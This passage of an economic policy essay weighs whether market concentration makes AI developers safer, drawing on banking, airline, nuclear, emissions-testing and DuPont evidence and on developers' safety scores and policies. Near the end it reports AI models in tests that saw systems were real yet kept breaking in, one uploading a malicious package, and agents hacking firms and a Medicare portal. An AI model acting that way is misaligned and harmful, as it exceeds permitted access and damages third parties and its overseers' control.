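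The agreements also suit safety testing better than pacing. To verify a slowdown, rivals need to know how much computing power a company puts into research and what its unreleased models can do. Companies guard this information, so a right to redact confidential material could remove what rivals most need to see. Delayed publication brings back the lag that makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

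METR now works inside two leading competitors, which makes it a natural candidate for the auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. It could compare the two companies in a way that neither could alone. But competitors that trade sensitive information through a go-between can get into the same legal trouble as those that trade it directly. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists sharing such information among the main antitrust risks of safety collaboration. An auditor could reduce the risk by telling each company only whether the others had kept to the limit. Nobody has yet given METR that task, and there is no limit for it to check.

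### Whom a slowdown would serve

Some critics agree that the race is dangerous but object to who would be in charge of ending it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and thinks a handful of unrestrained companies fighting over market share is likely to produce the worst outcomes. But Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was about to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself and wants people to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

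A company in the lead gains from a rule that slows every developer equally, because its lead lasts longer and its existing models earn money for longer before better ones replace them. It would gain even if AI were perfectly safe, so Anthropic's support for a common limit is only weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thinks AI is.

The same theory explains Altman's and Musk's support for the idea less well, since a slowdown would keep their companies in second place or worse. They may have thought that a joint slowdown would protect all the leaders from newcomers. They may also have been frightened, or have expected nothing to come of it.

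In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but they want safety talks to go ahead under a proper structure. A broad exemption would be hard to defend because companies that can lawfully meet to discuss how fast to develop AI could easily move on to discussing prices, customers and wages. Felstead, who is much more sympathetic to a pause, also opposes any general exemption and wants conditions that keep a narrow one from becoming cover for ordinary collusion.

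A limit on research alone would differ from a classic cartel, which raises prices by selling less. If developers in Gan's model cut research from 50% of their computing power to 5%, the share available for customers would double, from 45% to 90%, and today's services might become cheaper. But customers would wait longer for better models, and antitrust law protects competition to develop new products as well as competition to sell existing ones. Still, a court or an agency could check fairly easily whether the companies had limited only research or had also restricted sales.

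Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. People who doubt that would still object to the same companies racing more slowly.

The administration's position is also odd, because it dismissed the exemption as a scheme by the largest companies to protect themselves and then left those companies largely to police their own safety. If their motives are too doubtful for them to agree on a speed limit, that is also a reason to put more than a moral obligation behind the audits. A statute would address both problems, since legislators would set the limit and the companies would need no exemption to obey it. Amodei now says he wants a statute, and the companies that supported him in September could show they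 meant it by lobbying for the 60-to-90-day wait.

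## What market power did to safety in other dangerous industries

Models of an AI race depend on values that nobody has observed, such as how much a head start is worth. Banks, airlines, nuclear plants and chemical companies have put the public at risk for much longer than AI companies have, and economists have measured how profit and competition affected the care they took. None of these industries is a close match for AI, because most of the harm was far smaller than a catastrophe and regulators had decades to learn from it. But if protection from competition generally makes companies careful, their safety records should show some sign of it.

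### Banks with something to lose

For much of the twentieth century, American law limited who could open a bank and where, which protected existing banks' profits. This made a bank's charter, its license to operate, valuable, and the owners lost it if the bank failed. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that valuable charters had kept banks cautious until competition reduced the charters' value.

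In an invented example, a bank has $100 million in loans, funded by $95 million from insured depositors and $5 million from its owners. It can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $15 million. The bet loses $2.5 million on average. But if the bet fails, the owners lose only their $5 million and the deposit insurer pays the other $10 million, so the owners would gain $2.5 million on average.

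Now suppose the charter is worth $8 million in future profits. Failure would cost the owners $13 million, so the bet would lose them $1.5 million on average and they would turn it down. If competition pushed the charter's value below $5 million, they would accept. Deposit insurance doesn't discourage them if it charges every bank the same rate regardless of risk, as it did in the system Keeley studied.

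The data, described in an earlier version of the paper (Keeley 1988), cover 85 large American bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Measures of bank risk rose as charters lost value. Many later studies have also found that banks with valuable charters take less risk.

*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) reviewed the research on competition and bank risk and called the evidence "mixed". It also showed how market power could make a bank riskier. A bank with few competitors can charge more for loans, and a borrower who owes more has more reason to take risks.

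Suppose a business with no other assets borrows $100,000. It can choose a safe project that returns $112,000, or a risky one that has a 60% chance of returning $115,000 and otherwise returns nothing. At 5% interest, the safe project leaves the business $7,000 and the risky one leaves it $6,000 on average, so it chooses the safe project. At 10%, the safe project leaves it $2,000 and the risky one $3,000 on average, so it chooses the risky project, and the bank has a 40% chance of losing its money.

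This argument is strongest if borrowers all fail together. If some default while others repay, the extra interest from those who repay helps cover the losses, and market power could make the bank either safer or riskier.

*Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007) examined about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialized countries. In both samples, banks that faced more competition were less likely to fail. This doesn't refute Keeley, because places with few banks may differ in other ways that affect failures. Economists still disagree about whether competition makes banks safer.

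Expected bailouts can make owners more willing to take risks. Suppose the government would rescue the bank with the $8 million charter half the times it failed, and that in a rescue the owners would lose their $5 million but keep the charter. The bet would then be worth $0.5 million to them, so they would take it. Governments are more likely to rescue a bank that much of the economy depends on. Concentration can therefore make a charter more valuable while making its owners less afraid of losing it. A rescue that took the charter away from the owners would not have this effect.

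Keeley's theory resembles the argument that a rich AI developer has more to lose. But bank supervisors can close a bank when its capital falls too low, so an owner who takes risks may lose the charter well before the bank runs out of money. An AI developer that cuts back on safety testing faces no comparable loss unless something goes wrong. The law also protected banks from new competitors, whereas an AI developer can lose its business to a faster rival even if it never has an accident.

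The theory about borrowers may apply to AI too. If a dominant developer charged more for its model, companies that build products on it might have less to spend on their own safeguards.

### Airline profits and accidents

An airline that is short of money can put off maintenance or cut training. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) tested whether this leads to accidents, using data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. It compared each airline's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) with its accidents the following year, controlling for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes that affected every airline in a given year.

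A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This makes it less likely that the result is explained by some airlines having managers who were good at both profit and safety.

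The link between profits and safety seems to come mostly from the smaller airlines in the sample. Rose found no clear effect for the largest ones, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The contrast is sharper in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4–8% fewer reported incidents, while among the largest, higher profits went with more reports. These data are less reliable, because an airline that takes safety seriously may report more of its incidents.

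Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have had less trouble raising money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration may have watched them more closely. Either explanation would weaken the case for making Google safer by making it richer. The finding better supports keeping a struggling developer out of financial trouble.

Profit is also different from protection against competition. The United States deregulated the airline industry in 1978, and Rose's data show no increase in accident risk afterward.

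A later study by Madsen found a more complicated link between profit and safety in 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than their targets. Accidents were 7% less likely for each 10% deviation from the target.

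In Madsen's data, airlines near their profit targets were the most dangerous, whereas Rose's pattern would predict the most danger at the least profitable airlines. Near the target, a small saving on safety could decide whether an airline reached it, though Madsen doubts that managers make this trade consciously. *Racing to the Precipice* similarly finds that teams cut more corners when the race is close. If AI developers behave this way, a developer's distance from its next goal may affect safety as much as its wealth does.

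Both studies concern accidents that kill or injure an airline's own customers and crew, so customers, crew and insurers all have strong reasons to care about its safety record. Airlines in Rose's sample also averaged 1.3 accidents of some kind a year, which was enough to learn from. An AI catastrophe could kill people who never used the product, and no developer has a record of past catastrophes for customers or insurers to examine.

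Rose and Gan measure different things, but nothing in the airline data suggests that a financial cushion alone could reduce risk nearly as much as a monopoly does in Gan's model.

### Nuclear plants after they were sold

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared sold and unsold reactors before and after the sales and found that safety improved at the ones sold.

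In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) reports declines at the sold plants in sudden unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare. In a separate study, Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the sold plants also produced more electricity, an increase of 10 percentage points.

Hausman's explanation is that safety problems can force a plant to shut down, and a competitive plant loses sales while it is shut down. A traditional utility had less to lose because regulators set its prices to cover its costs. In this case, exposure to the market may have given owners a stronger reason to run their plants well.

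But the sales also concentrated ownership of the plants, as buyers such as Exelon and Entergy came to run several reactors each while the market for their electricity became more competitive. We can't separate the effects of these two changes by comparing sold and unsold reactors. A company with a large fleet might be safer because it can apply lessons from one plant to the others, which would be an advantage of size rather than market power.

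The improvement itself is also in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods in this research. The estimated effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms. The more cautious conclusion is that the sales did not reduce safety, as critics had feared they would, and may have improved it.

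Neither side could measure the risk of a meltdown. Hausman assumes that this risk rises and falls with smaller safety problems, which is plausible but hard to check. An owner could get very good at preventing faults that interrupt sales and still spend too little on preventing a disaster that would cost far more than the company could pay.

Hausman also thinks the result depends on a strict regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner might keep a faulty reactor running for the revenue. The incentive to make repairs may also weaken at a plant that is about to close, since it won't have future sales to protect.

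American nuclear operators also inspect each other. After the Three Mile Island accident, they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experts to evaluate members' plants. INPO works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. An operator that ignored its peers' criticism would still have to answer to the government.

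INPO's own effect on risk is hard to measure because every American operator belongs to it, leaving no outsiders for comparison. Its history is good evidence that competitors can share safety information and criticize each other, but not that they could do without a regulator.

The AI industry has begun to get inspectors, but METR and the other embedded evaluators can't order a company to stop. The US government can, and did in June, but it has no published standard for doing so. A nuclear operator knows that a serious safety problem will probably stop its sales, while an AI developer can often keep selling a model after a near miss. The developer therefore lacks the incentive that Hausman thinks made nuclear plants safer.

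### Garages that pass dirty cars

The clearest evidence that competition can harm safety comes from car emissions tests. New York licenses private garages to do the tests and sets the price. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage a driver chooses. A garage that fails a car risks losing the driver's repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

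*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. It compared pass rates at garages with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, controlling for neighborhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage.

| Tests included | Change in pass rate for each extra nearby garage (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All tests | 0.09 |
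| Tests at established garages | 0.07 |
| Tests at garages in their first year | 0.29 |
| Cars from model years 1996–2000 | 0.25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Luxury cars | No clear effect |

Because 93% of cars already passed, an increase of 0.07 percentage points means that about one in every 100 cars that would have failed now passes. As in Gan's model, the biggest change comes from ending a monopoly. Bennett and colleagues estimate that the first competitor raises the pass rate about three times as much as the average competitor does, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth competitor.

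Several details suggest that garages were cheating to keep customers. Garages that served only a company's or government's own vehicles did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Luxury car owners, who were less likely to switch garages, got no clear benefit from competition. New garages, which had to win customers and often closed within two years, responded most strongly to competition.

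Competition had almost no effect on pass rates for newer cars, which faced a stricter test than older ones. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets indicators that show whether the car has checked its own systems. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two indicators unset, while newer cars could have only one, which made it harder to pass them by erasing the codes. A test that is hard to fake may therefore protect the public even when the companies giving it compete fiercely.

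In 2010 the state inspected every garage at least once, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. But a dishonest test is hard to catch after the car has left.

Later research suggests that the pattern in New York also holds elsewhere. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, studied 22.5 million Swedish roadworthiness tests from 2010 to 2015. Sweden had designed its market to discourage inspectors from breaking the rules, yet stations that faced more competition were more lenient.

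Carmakers may respond to competition in the same way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared cars' real emissions with the standards they had to meet. The research found more cheating where competition was fiercer, measured by a company's market share and the number of similar cars on sale.

The garages resemble AI evaluators more than AI developers because they sell test results. Developers have promised to hire outside auditors. If they can choose those auditors and switch after a bad report, having more auditors to choose from could make the reports more lenient. A single auditor, or one that a regulator assigns, would have less reason to please the developer. This is an argument for having fewer auditors, but it has little bearing on how many companies should build AI.

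Developers could face similar pressure if customers wanted a model with fewer safeguards and would switch developers to get one. But AI companies also compete on price and on what their models can do, while New York's garages could not cut their prices. Many business customers want safeguards, so the pressure should be strongest where a safeguard protects only people other than the customer.

### DuPont and two chemicals

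DuPont, a large, diversified chemical company, made two decisions in the 1980s that support opposite views of powerful companies. One concerned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs and had resisted limits on them for years, but in 1986 it supported an international limit, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making them.

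DuPont was also developing substitutes, but they cost more than CFCs, so customers had little reason to buy them while CFCs were legal. A limit on CFCs that bound every producer would help create a market for substitutes, and DuPont, with its large research budget, was well placed to win it. This fits the theory that a powerful firm will support a strict rule when the rule hurts its competitors more than it hurts the firm.

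We can't tell from this case how much the commercial motive mattered, because the evidence that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer became much stronger in the same years. The case is also an imperfect precedent for AI, because DuPont could sell its customers a substitute that did the same job as CFCs. An AI developer that slowed its research could keep selling its existing models, but it would have no safe substitute for the stronger ones it had delayed.

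The other decision concerned C8, also known as PFOA, which DuPont used to make Teflon. In 1984, managers learned that C8 had reached the drinking water of communities near a plant in West Virginia. They already knew that it was toxic, built up in people's blood and did not break down in the environment. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used internal documents from later lawsuits to work out what the company stood to gain and lose.

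| Effect of DuPont's choice | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from continuing to use C8 | About $1.1 billion |
| Cost of burning the waste in an incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Harm to nearby residents' health | At least $369 million |
| Legal penalties DuPont eventually paid | About $100 million |

The estimate of harm is deliberately low, because it covers only six diseases among 70,000 people and leaves out all environmental damage. Even by this estimate, the incinerator would have prevented harm worth many times its cost while letting DuPont keep making Teflon. Instead of building it, DuPont more than doubled production.

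For shareholders, though, the incinerator made sense only if it saved more in penalties than it cost. Spending $18.8 million to avoid a $100 million penalty pays off if the chance of having to pay the penalty is above about 19%. Shapira and Zingales think the chance would have looked lower than that in 1984.

DuPont's punishment depended on four strokes of luck for its victims. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case of a local farming family. DuPont staff had written candid emails without realizing that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The lawyers then spent settlement money on a huge health study, which linked C8 to disease. If these events were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all four was 6.25%.

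Delay further reduced the cost of the penalties to DuPont. The company paid about $1.1 billion in all, mostly in 2005 and 2017. At the interest rate Shapira and Zingales use, a dollar paid in 2017 was worth less than five cents in 1984.

The 19% leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation. If that damage had amounted to another $100 million in 1984, the incinerator would have made financial sense at any chance above 9%. That is still above 6.25%, but close enough that a more cautious manager might have decided differently.

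The documents also don't prove that executives made this calculation. A memo from the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that C8 was not a health hazard at low exposure, though it left out important findings. An earlier version of the study, Shapira and Zingales (2017), concluded that polluting was the company's best choice under reasonable assumptions about the chance of detection. That conclusion is about the company's incentives, so it would hold even if the managers had deceived themselves.

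The C8 case is strong evidence against the view that large, diversified companies will be careful because they have more to lose. DuPont had many other products and an excellent reputation. Its managers thought that replacing C8 would put $100–200 million of profit a year at risk. The company could easily have afforded the incinerator, which would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, but punishment was so unlikely that it had no financial need to build it.

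After a study of rats suggested that C8 could cause birth defects, DuPont moved women out of the unit that used the chemical but didn't warn the surrounding community. One possible reason is that workers knew they were exposed and could have blamed the company if they got sick, while the neighbors didn't know the chemical existed.

Regulators knew little more, because a 1976 federal law exempted chemicals already in use from testing unless the Environmental Protection Agency had evidence of a substantial risk, and the companies held most of that evidence. In 1991 the agency offered reduced penalties for late reports, and companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years. That year, DuPont scientists asked for money to study C8 further, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued."

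A sudden AI catastrophe would be much harder to hide than a slow poison, and the penalties would not be decades away, so the comparison is weaker for the disaster itself. It is closer for the warning signs, because a developer may be the only one who knows that a model behaved dangerously in an internal test. California's SB 53 relies on developers to report serious incidents, so it could have the same weakness as the 1976 law. Evaluators inside the companies can partly fix this if they are able to publish what they find.

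Shapira and Zingales picked DuPont partly because it seemed an unlikely offender. A single case like this shows that a company's wealth and reputation can fail to protect the public, but not how often they fail.

### Which of these conditions AI has

The cases differ in whether companies had enough profit to absorb extra costs, whether outsiders could detect the harm, whether one company's failure hurt the others, and whether anyone outside the industry could enforce the rules.

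| Case | Profit cushion | Harm easy to detect | Shared reputation | Outside enforcer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Large until competition grew | Partly | Strong in a panic | Strong | Disputed |
| Airlines | Varied | Yes, for crashes | Partial | Strong | Slightly fewer accidents with higher profits, mainly at smaller airlines |
| Nuclear plants | Large | Yes, for shutdowns | Strong | Strong | Safety no worse after the sales, perhaps better |
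| Emissions tests | Small for new garages | No | Weak | Present, but cheating was hard to catch | More competition, more leniency |
| CFCs | Large, with new products coming | Yes, once the science was clear | Shared by all producers | An international treaty | DuPont supported a phase-out |
| C8 | Large | No, for decades | Weak while the harm was secret | Weak | DuPont kept polluting |

Six cases that researchers chose for different reasons can't show which condition matters most. But a profit cushion doesn't predict the outcome well, since DuPont had one in both of its cases and the results differed. Outsiders had trouble seeing the harm in the two worst cases, C8 and the emissions tests. Safety held up best at the nuclear plants, where an enforcer could see faults and stop the business over them.

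The largest AI developers have a financial cushion, though for those that specialize in AI it could shrink quickly in a slump. Smaller developers may have less of one, and the evidence from airlines and garages suggests that their safety practices deserve the closest attention.

AI developers share a reputation to some extent, but they have not yet had an accident like Three Mile Island to make them police each other.

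Outsiders would notice a swarm of agents attacking computers across the internet, but they would have much more trouble noticing that a developer had shortened its tests or that someone had given a model a hidden loyalty.

Outside enforcement is the weakest part, because no American agency routinely licenses frontier models against a published safety standard. Letting the leading developers merge would enlarge the financial cushion they already have, but it would not by itself create an outside enforcer or make hidden risks easier to see.

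## What the largest AI developers have done with their advantage

AI companies have a much shorter safety record than banks or airlines, but it covers both diversified companies and ones that depend on AI. It also includes a few weeks when Anthropic had a model that no competitor seemed able to match. If size, profit or a lead makes a developer more careful, there should be some sign of it by now. A lead also has to last long enough for the developer to do something useful with it.

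### How the developers score on safety

The newest independent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It covers nine companies, using evidence gathered up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas that range from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, on a scale from A (4 points) to F (0 points). The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas.

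| Company | Main business of the company or its parent | Score | Overall grade | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | AI | 2.28 | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Advertising | 2.01 | C | C- | D |
| Meta | Advertising | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | AI | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Online retail | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
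| xAI | Rockets and satellite internet | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | AI | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | AI | 0.33 | F | F | F |

(The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall. Its score is just short of the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.)

The four companies with other large businesses average 1.21 and the five that depend on AI average 1.32, a difference too small to mean anything. xAI only became part of SpaceX in February, and counting it as an AI-only company would reverse the order, with the diversified companies averaging 1.40 and the others 1.21.

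The pattern looks clearer among the five American companies, where both specialists score higher than all three diversified companies. But with only five companies, the specialists would take the top two places one time in ten even if diversification had nothing to do with safety, so the result doesn't prove much.

The three companies with the strongest models also have the three highest safety scores, which would happen by chance one time in 84. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a long enough search through data on nine companies will turn up some pattern. A lead and a high score may also have a common cause, such as a large research staff. And the causes of a high score may have nothing to do with market position. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI partly over safety, so their company would probably score well in any market.

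Following one company over time avoids some of these problems. In the previous edition, xAI had a D and ranked fourth of eight, according to Fortune (2025). It then joined SpaceX, which gave it a much richer parent, and fell to an F. However, xAI also did not answer the institute's survey, which it had answered before, so part of the fall may reflect the missing response rather than worse practice. Meta, which was already rich, rose from sixth to fourth.

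The ratings also measure what companies disclose more than how safe their models are. The institute can't check most of what companies tell it and assumes official reports are true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs. The institute also campaigns on the subject. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and a company could reasonably decline to do either.

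Another nonprofit, SaferAI, updated its ratings of safety frameworks in July. Those ratings aren't much of an independent check on the institute's grades in that area, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its grading.

Still, differences in disclosure can't easily explain some of the findings. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Meta shared details of a reasonable policy, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops a former employee from criticizing it. They also cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. That is less than Meta takes in on an average day, which weakens the argument that a diversified company will be careful because a scandal could hurt its other products.

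The Future of Life Institute hopes its grades will counteract competition by putting companies' reputations at risk. Meta, the company that responded most clearly, improved by about a third of a grade.

### Dropping the promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise on February 24, 2026.

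Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

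This is the racing argument in almost the same words economists use. Saying it also risked Anthropic's reputation, much of which rested on the promise. Anthropic had raised $30 billion twelve days earlier, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the change.

Competition is not the whole explanation either. In a post about the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high.
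- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- Some of the safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to build. A RAND report had found that security good enough to stop the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

A monopolist would have all three problems, but it could stop and wait for better tests and safeguards without a competitor overtaking it. So competition explains why Anthropic gave up on pausing, but not why the safeguard requirements were so hard to meet.

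The diversified companies did no better. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their commitments to pause, as has OpenAI. Google and Meta could have paused AI development for a year and supported themselves with advertising revenue. This is some of the best evidence against the view that other income makes a developer patient. They behaved as if their position in AI mattered most, and cash reserves don't protect that position. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the institute's report to mean that voluntary safety commitments had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

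One promise in Anthropic's new policy is a test of whether a lead improves safety. It applies once Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could fit two years of AI progress into one. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It can end the delay early if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic separately promises that if all its competitors have strong safeguards, it will match them, and delay if necessary to do so.

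Having fewer competitors would make the first promise more likely to apply. Suppose each competitor has an independent 70% chance of being far behind. Anthropic would then have a 70% chance of a clear lead with one competitor, but only a 24% chance with four. Foreign competitors count too, so a merger between American companies would have only a limited effect.

The promise has a large loophole, because Anthropic decides whether the evidence of a lead is clear. Developers keep their unreleased models secret, so the evidence will rarely be clear. In April, Anthropic (2026) added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this doesn't commit the company to anything.

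Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. He also describes a wider worry that if Anthropic can't make such a commitment, nobody else has much reason to. A promise that a company can rewrite when it becomes hard to keep is weak evidence of what the company would do with a real lead.

### What a three-week lead bought

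Six weeks after changing its policy, Anthropic had something close to a real lead. On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Some of the model's working attacks cost less than $50 to produce, according to the Future of Life Institute.

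Anthropic withheld Mythos from general sale. It gave access to eleven large organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It offered up to $100 million of free use.

As supporters of concentration would predict, a developer with a clear lead gave up sales to reduce a danger that would have fallen mostly on other people. Anthropic also knew its lead was temporary, and warned that other developers would soon have the same capability.

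The advantage turned out to be very limited. Only 23 days later, on April 30, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. Willison (2026) noted at the time that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it was the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, though the network had no active defenses. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did just as well with more help from its user.

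Anthropic may have kept some of its lead. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes later tests in which a newer version of Mythos completed the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. That difference could easily be due to chance. But Mythos also completed a harder simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The three weeks gave Anthropic's partners more time to repair software. Some had already been using Mythos for several weeks before the announcement, so they had perhaps two months before a comparable model was widely available. But they couldn't repair everything in that time, and small businesses had to wait for others to fix the programs they used. A cautious release by a dominant company can still favor its investors. The early users included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had all invested in Anthropic.

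Competition made the restriction less useful, but Anthropic still kept Mythos off general sale after GPT-5.5 appeared. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explained that neither the company nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had good enough safeguards for a general release. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, in June, whereas a developer that thought only about the race would have released something in May.

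A skeptic could reply that Anthropic gave up little by restricting Mythos, since it had other models to sell and calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity. In Gan's model of the race, a 23-day head start improves a developer's odds against a competitor by only about 6%, so the developer loses very little by giving it up. That makes the restriction weak evidence about what a developer would do with a year's lead, because it would have far more to gain from using a lead that long.

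The arrangement has since become permanent. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can use. Fable's safeguards block or limit its help with risky work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while organizations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos. A developer needs good safeguards to release a model this way, but it doesn't need to be ahead of its competitors.

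### Late reports and escaped tests

Google has more money than any other leading developer, and publishing a safety report costs almost nothing by comparison. Yet it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before publishing the model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental. TechCrunch's headline, *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), suggests a better explanation, which is that Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI and could speed up its releases more easily than its safety reporting.

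Smaller companies have done the same or worse. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one in August. OpenAI never published a separate report for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI also acknowledged to the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". If a model is dangerous because of what it might do inside the company, such testing comes too late.

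Competition is a plausible cause of all these delays, but the developers' size seems to have made no difference. The remedy didn't involve size either. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, so a company that publishes on time no longer has to worry about competitors saving time by publishing late.

The security incidents of 2026 are harder to blame on competition. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but the tests were mistakenly left connected to the internet. The models saw signs that the systems were real and mostly carried on anyway. One uploaded a malicious package to a public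 software library.

Other developers had similar accidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. In one, an agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government didn't hear about it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

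Two of these four developers are conglomerates and two are specialists, so both types make these mistakes. Hurry may have contributed, but nobody has shown that it did, and a monopolist's engineers could also connect a test to the internet by accident. Fewer laboratories would mean fewer chances for this to happen, unless the remaining ones ran more tests. The models' reckless behavior was a failure of training, and it occurred at companies with very different finances.

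Having several developers may have helped the public learn about break-ins at these companies. Three of them disclosed or confirmed break-ins within about six weeks of each other, and one company's admission probably led journalists to question the others. A monopolist would have had no competitor whose admission could prompt those questions.

### Does AI tend toward monopoly?

These cases suggest that a lead can make a developer more careful, at least when caution requires little sacrifice, but that wealth from other sources has little such effect. The next question is whether a developer could keep a lead for years.

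*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) disputes Vipra and Korinek's view that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly. It accepts that training is expensive but argues that the cost is small compared with the size of the market.

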